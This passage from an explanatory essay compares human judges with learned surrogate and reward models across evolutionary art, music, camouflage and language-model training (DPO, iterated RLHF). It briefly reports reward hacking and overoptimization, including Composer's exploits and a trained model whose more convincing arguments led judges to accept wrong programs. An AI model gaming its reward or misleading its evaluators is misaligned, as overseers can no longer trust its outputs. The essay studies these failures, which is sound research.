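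Users promoted only about 8 percent of designs, and the team found no rule that predicted which ones. In one session, all the promoted designs had low stiffness, but so did many that the user demoted. The surrogate could therefore filter out poor designs but couldn't identify excellent ones.

The surrogate also agreed with the new users more often (77 percent) than with the researcher whose ratings had shaped it (73 percent). Kamalian and colleagues suggest that some users trusted its guesses and changed them only when they strongly disagreed. If so, the guesses partly determined the judgments they were supposed to predict, which made the surrogate look more accurate than it was. The team could have tested for this by hiding the guesses from some users.

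A surrogate trained on other people can help from the first screen only if those people have similar standards. Henmi, Iwashita and Takagi (2006), in *Interactive Evolutionary Computation with Evaluation Characteristics of Multi-IEC Users*, measured how much people disagreed on four tasks. Ten or eleven people rated the same 15 items from one to five.

| What people rated | Typical difference between two people, in points |
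|---|---|
| Quality of a micromachine design | 1.1 |
| Lighting suited to a film heroine | 1.5 |
| How cool a logo looked | 1.8 |
| How much they liked a logo | 1.9 |

Two people who picked numbers from one to five at random would typically differ by about 2 points. One person's favourite logos were therefore almost useless for predicting another's. In simulations, borrowed surrogates sped up the search at the levels of disagreement found for micromachines and lighting, but not at the level found for logos. Takagi warns that a search with a badly matched surrogate can do worse than a search without one.

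Surrogates also weaken the user's control. Sfikas, Liapis and Yannakakis (2023) note in *Controllable Exploration of a Design Space via Interactive Quality Diversity* that a surrogate may react too strongly or too weakly to the user's latest choice. For example, someone who has been choosing images of faces, then sees an unexpected car and wants to pursue it, may have to choose cars repeatedly before the surrogate stops favoring faces.

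### A surrogate as a filter

In many of these systems, the surrogate selects the candidates the person sees, and the person still chooses among them. In Henmi and colleagues' simulated search, for example, a surrogate scored 200 candidates, and the user saw the 18 highest-scoring ones plus two from the previous generation.

The worked example from the theory section shows why this is attractive. The standard deviations are again 1 for true value, 0.5 each for judge bias and judge noise, and 1 for model error, but there are now 1,000 candidates.

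| How the winner is chosen | Candidates a person judges | True value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| A person picks from 16 random candidates | 16 | 1.44 |
| The model picks from all 1,000 | 0 | 2.16 |
| The model picks 16 from 1,000, and a person picks from those | 16 | about 2.6 |
| A person picks from all 1,000 | 1,000 | 2.65 |

The filter achieves nearly the same result as judging every candidate, with less than 2 percent of the human effort. But it does not correct for the judge's bias. In all four cases, the winner has one unit of bias for every four units of true value.

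The filter works this well only because the model's errors are mild. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 candidates contain a trick that always gets the model's highest score but has no effect on people or on true value. Those candidates fill all 16 places on the screen, so the good ones never reach the person, who then does no better than with 16 random candidates.

### Tunes and paintings

Johanson and Poli, in *GP-Music*, compared human judges with a learned substitute on short tunes. Users bred pleasant tunes over ten generations of 20. A neural network trained on a user's ratings then replaced the user in searches of up to 50 generations of 500 tunes. These searches could cover 25,000 tunes instead of 200, but their best tunes were generally not as nice.

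This result is worse than the worked example would predict. With those numbers of candidates, even its poor model would beat the live judge, by about 2.7 to 2.2. Breeding differs from picking from one large batch, but the result suggests that the network's errors were larger than those of the model in the example, or grew as the tunes became less like those it was trained on.

*Collaborative Interactive Evolution of Art in the Latent Space* (Hall and Yaman, 2024) made a more careful comparison using paintings. An image generator trained on 81,444 artworks produced 15 random pictures. Starting from these, Hall and Yaman ran one search guided by people and another guided by NIMA, a program trained on people's ratings of more than 250,000 photographs. In the human-guided search, five people rated every picture from one to ten for 25 generations, and the average ratings determined which pictures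 were used to produce the next generation.

Each search raised the scores it was optimizing. NIMA's scores rose quickly and then levelled off, while the human ratings rose steadily to the end. Hall and Yaman then asked 31 new people to compare ten of the best pictures from each search with random ones. They preferred the human-guided pictures 60 percent of the time and the NIMA-guided ones 49 percent of the time, no better than chance. NIMA had given high scores to blurred pictures with indistinct shapes.

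NIMA's score therefore rose without any improvement that people could see, as in reward hacking, although the pictures didn't become worse than random ones. NIMA was trained on photographs, which may have prepared it poorly for judging paintings. It also dates from 2018, so a newer model might do better.

The human search also used NIMA. Before anyone saw the mutated pictures, both searches tried to improve them by making 100 small changes and keeping those that raised NIMA's score. In a separate test, people preferred the result of this step only 51 percent of the time. It made some pictures much better and others much worse. In one pair, only 10 percent of people preferred the changed version. The live judges could choose only from pictures that had been through this step, so a search guided only by people might have done better.

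Other features of the experiment make the 60 percent less certain. Hall and Yaman ran the human search only once. Their significance test counted 310 separate answers, but these concerned only ten pairs of pictures, so a few strong pictures could account for much of the result. Also, when two pictures were too similar, the program replaced one with a new random picture, and 14 of the 17 replacements got above-average ratings. The judges may have rewarded novelty, or breeding may not have improved the other pictures much.

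### Patterns that only a network recognises

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015), in *Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled*, evolved pictures with the same encoding as Picbreeder but replaced the human judges with a learned one, an image-recognition network trained on labelled photographs. A picture scored well if the network gave high confidence to a particular object, such as a school bus. Evolution produced abstract patterns that people could not recognise but that the network labelled with near certainty, including a set of yellow and black stripes that it labelled a school bus.

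On Picbreeder, users' choices turned the same kind of mathematical expression into faces, butterflies and a skull. These results differ sharply from the network's, but the judges had different tasks. Picbreeder's users chose pictures they liked and were not asked to find a particular object, such as a school bus. The network had to choose from a fixed list of objects, with no option for "none of these". It also scored far more pictures than a person could.

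Even so, a person asked for a school bus would reject the striped picture at a glance. The weakness was in the network, and blind mutation was enough to find it. Blind mutation also found weaknesses in human vision in the camouflage experiments, but those experiments aimed to make people miss something, whereas the striped picture succeeded because the network classified it as a school bus.

Nguyen and colleagues tried to make their networks harder to fool by adding the misleading patterns to the training data as a separate category. After retraining, it was much harder to evolve new patterns that fooled the network trained on photographs. But evolution kept producing patterns that fooled the network trained on handwritten digits, however often they retrained it.

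Machado, Romero and Manaris (2008), in *Experiments in Computational Aesthetics*, had already used this cycle to make art. They trained a network to tell famous paintings from pictures their program had evolved, evolved new pictures that the network would classify as paintings, and retrained the network on the results. Each retraining blocked whatever had fooled the network before and pushed the program towards a new style. But nobody rated the new pictures, so the network learned to reject everything the program had made, good or bad.

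### A network that hunts for camouflage

After breeding camouflage against human players, Reynolds replaced the player with a population of 40 neural networks. At each step, three networks are given a photograph with three camouflaged disks, and each predicts where the most conspicuous one is. If the best prediction lands on a disk, an offspring of the other two replaces that disk. The networks keep training on pictures they have already been shown, and those that miss too often are also removed.

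A typical run takes 12,000 steps and about three and a half hours on a laptop. A human player makes only a fraction as many clicks, but the run also has a larger population, of 400 disks. It can therefore replace the whole population at most 30 times, not many more than in the human version.

Reynolds says the resulting disks are only occasionally good enough to fool a person for a moment. Nearly every run produces effective camouflage on easy backgrounds, but perhaps a third to a half do on hard ones, such as photographs with large patches of plain colour. Reynolds picked most of the published pictures by hand, and acknowledges that this makes it hard to tell how well the method works.

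Early versions of the networks also used a shortcut, often guessing the centre of the picture because it is the average position of all the disks. A disk there would have died however well it matched the background, so Reynolds stopped placing disks near the centre.

Reynolds measures progress by counting how often the original network, before it has learned from the run, fails to find a disk. This count rises during a run, but the original network is closely related to the networks that did the selecting, so it may miss the same things they do. Hancock and Troscianko's experiment, which timed human volunteers, gives better evidence about what people can see. Without a similar human test of Reynolds's disks, the machine version shows that networks can replace a person in the process, but not that the resulting camouflage is as good.

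### Language models with no separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on stored comparisons, has neither a separate reward model nor a live judge. It makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. In effect, every answer gets the score

score = τ × log(probability under the trained model / probability under the starting model)

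where τ is a constant that controls how far the model may drift. DPO puts these scores into the same Bradley–Terry formula that a reward model uses. The language model has therefore become its own reward model, and can be wrong about answers that nobody compared.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found overoptimization with DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, in language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, so the problem isn't specific to one loss function.

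A likely explanation is that the set of comparisons is fixed. Suppose the starting model gives two answers a probability of 10 percent each, and people preferred the first. Training could lower the first to 5 percent and the second to 1 percent. The first is now five times as likely as the second, so the model fits the human choice much better. But their combined probability has fallen from 20 to 6 percent, and the other 14 points have gone to answers no one has judged.

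### Fresh labels

Developers can come closer to live judging by collecting new comparisons as the model changes and retraining the reward model on them. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested this over several rounds. Overoptimization became less severe with each round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained. The most reliable approach was to start each round's training from the original language model, so that it didn't keep behavior learned from an earlier, worse reward model. However, this means each round can make less use of earlier progress.

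This fits a formula derived by Gao and colleagues, in which splitting optimization into k rounds produces a gain proportional to log k. A second round adds 0.69 units, a third 0.41 and a fourth 0.29. If that pattern holds, judging every candidate afresh would be better than retraining three times, but not in proportion to the extra effort.

The theory of Aouad and colleagues (2026) helps explain why new labels are more useful than extra old ones. The safe distance from the starting model grows only with the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons, so going one nat further takes about 2.7 times as many comparisons. Comparisons of the current model's answers presumably restart that count, because they concern the answers the next round of training will change.

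All three studies used a program as the source of truth, so the labels were as good in the last round as in the first. Human labels might get worse. In the reading experiment by Wen and colleagues, judges made more mistakes after the model was trained, because its arguments had become more convincing. If the same judges had then provided new labels for the reward model, they would have been labeling the answers that misled them most. Those labels would have made the reward model better at predicting the judges' verdicts without correcting the mistakes in them.

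Cursor trains Composer in five-hour cycles, which shows that very frequent refreshing is practical. But shorter rounds alone would not have prevented Composer's two exploits, which came from the data pipeline.

### What the judgements cost

Someone who judges 16 pictures in each of 20 generations judges 320 pictures in total. At 10 seconds each, that takes about 53 minutes, which is tiring but possible. Hall and Yaman's five judges each rated 375 paintings.

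Training a language model can easily require a million judgements. If reading and rating an answer takes 30 seconds, a million answers would take one person more than 8,300 hours, or about four years of full-time work. A thousand people could finish in just over eight hours each, but their standards would differ. At the same rate, one person would need 500 hours to choose the best of 60,000 answers to a single prompt, as in the largest test by Gao and colleagues.

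A reward model takes many hours of human judging to train and almost none afterwards. At 30 seconds each, 100,000 comparisons take 833 hours, and the resulting model can score any number of candidates. Live judging takes the same time for its first 100,000 candidates, and each further candidate adds another 30 seconds. It therefore takes less human time for a single logo or hearing-aid setting, but far more for a system that will answer millions of questions.

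The time per judgement also depends on what is being judged. A person can see in a second that a pattern of yellow stripes is not a school bus. Wen and colleagues gave their judges ten minutes for each program, and at that rate a million judgements would take almost 167,000 hours. Even with ten minutes, the judges accepted nearly half of the wrong programs. A reward model trained on their verdicts would have learned the same mistakes, so when quality is hard to see, a proper test is more reliable than live judging, but a reward model may not be.

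Noisy verdicts are different, because a reward model can average out the noise over many comparisons and so may choose better than one person.

| Condition | How live judging compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Few candidates | Wins | Johanson and Poli's users bred nicer tunes from 200 candidates than a learned judge did from as many as 25,000 |
| Quality visible at a glance | Wins | Nguyen and colleagues' network was almost certain about patterns that people couldn't recognise |
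| Personal taste | Wins | In Henmi and colleagues' test, people's ratings of logos differed almost as much as random ones, so one person's surrogate could not serve another |
| The judge's reaction is itself the goal | Wins | New viewers preferred Hall and Yaman's human-guided art to random pictures 60% of the time, and the program-guided art 49% of the time |
| Many candidates | Loses | The 60,000 answers per prompt that Gao and colleagues scored by program would take a person 500 hours |
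| Hidden quality | Loses to a proper test | Wen and colleagues' judges accepted 48% of wrong programs after training, although the full set of tests exposed them |
| Noisy verdicts | Loses to an accurate model | In the worked example, the best of 16 candidates has a true value of 1.44 when one person chooses, and 1.54 when a model with half that person's random error does |
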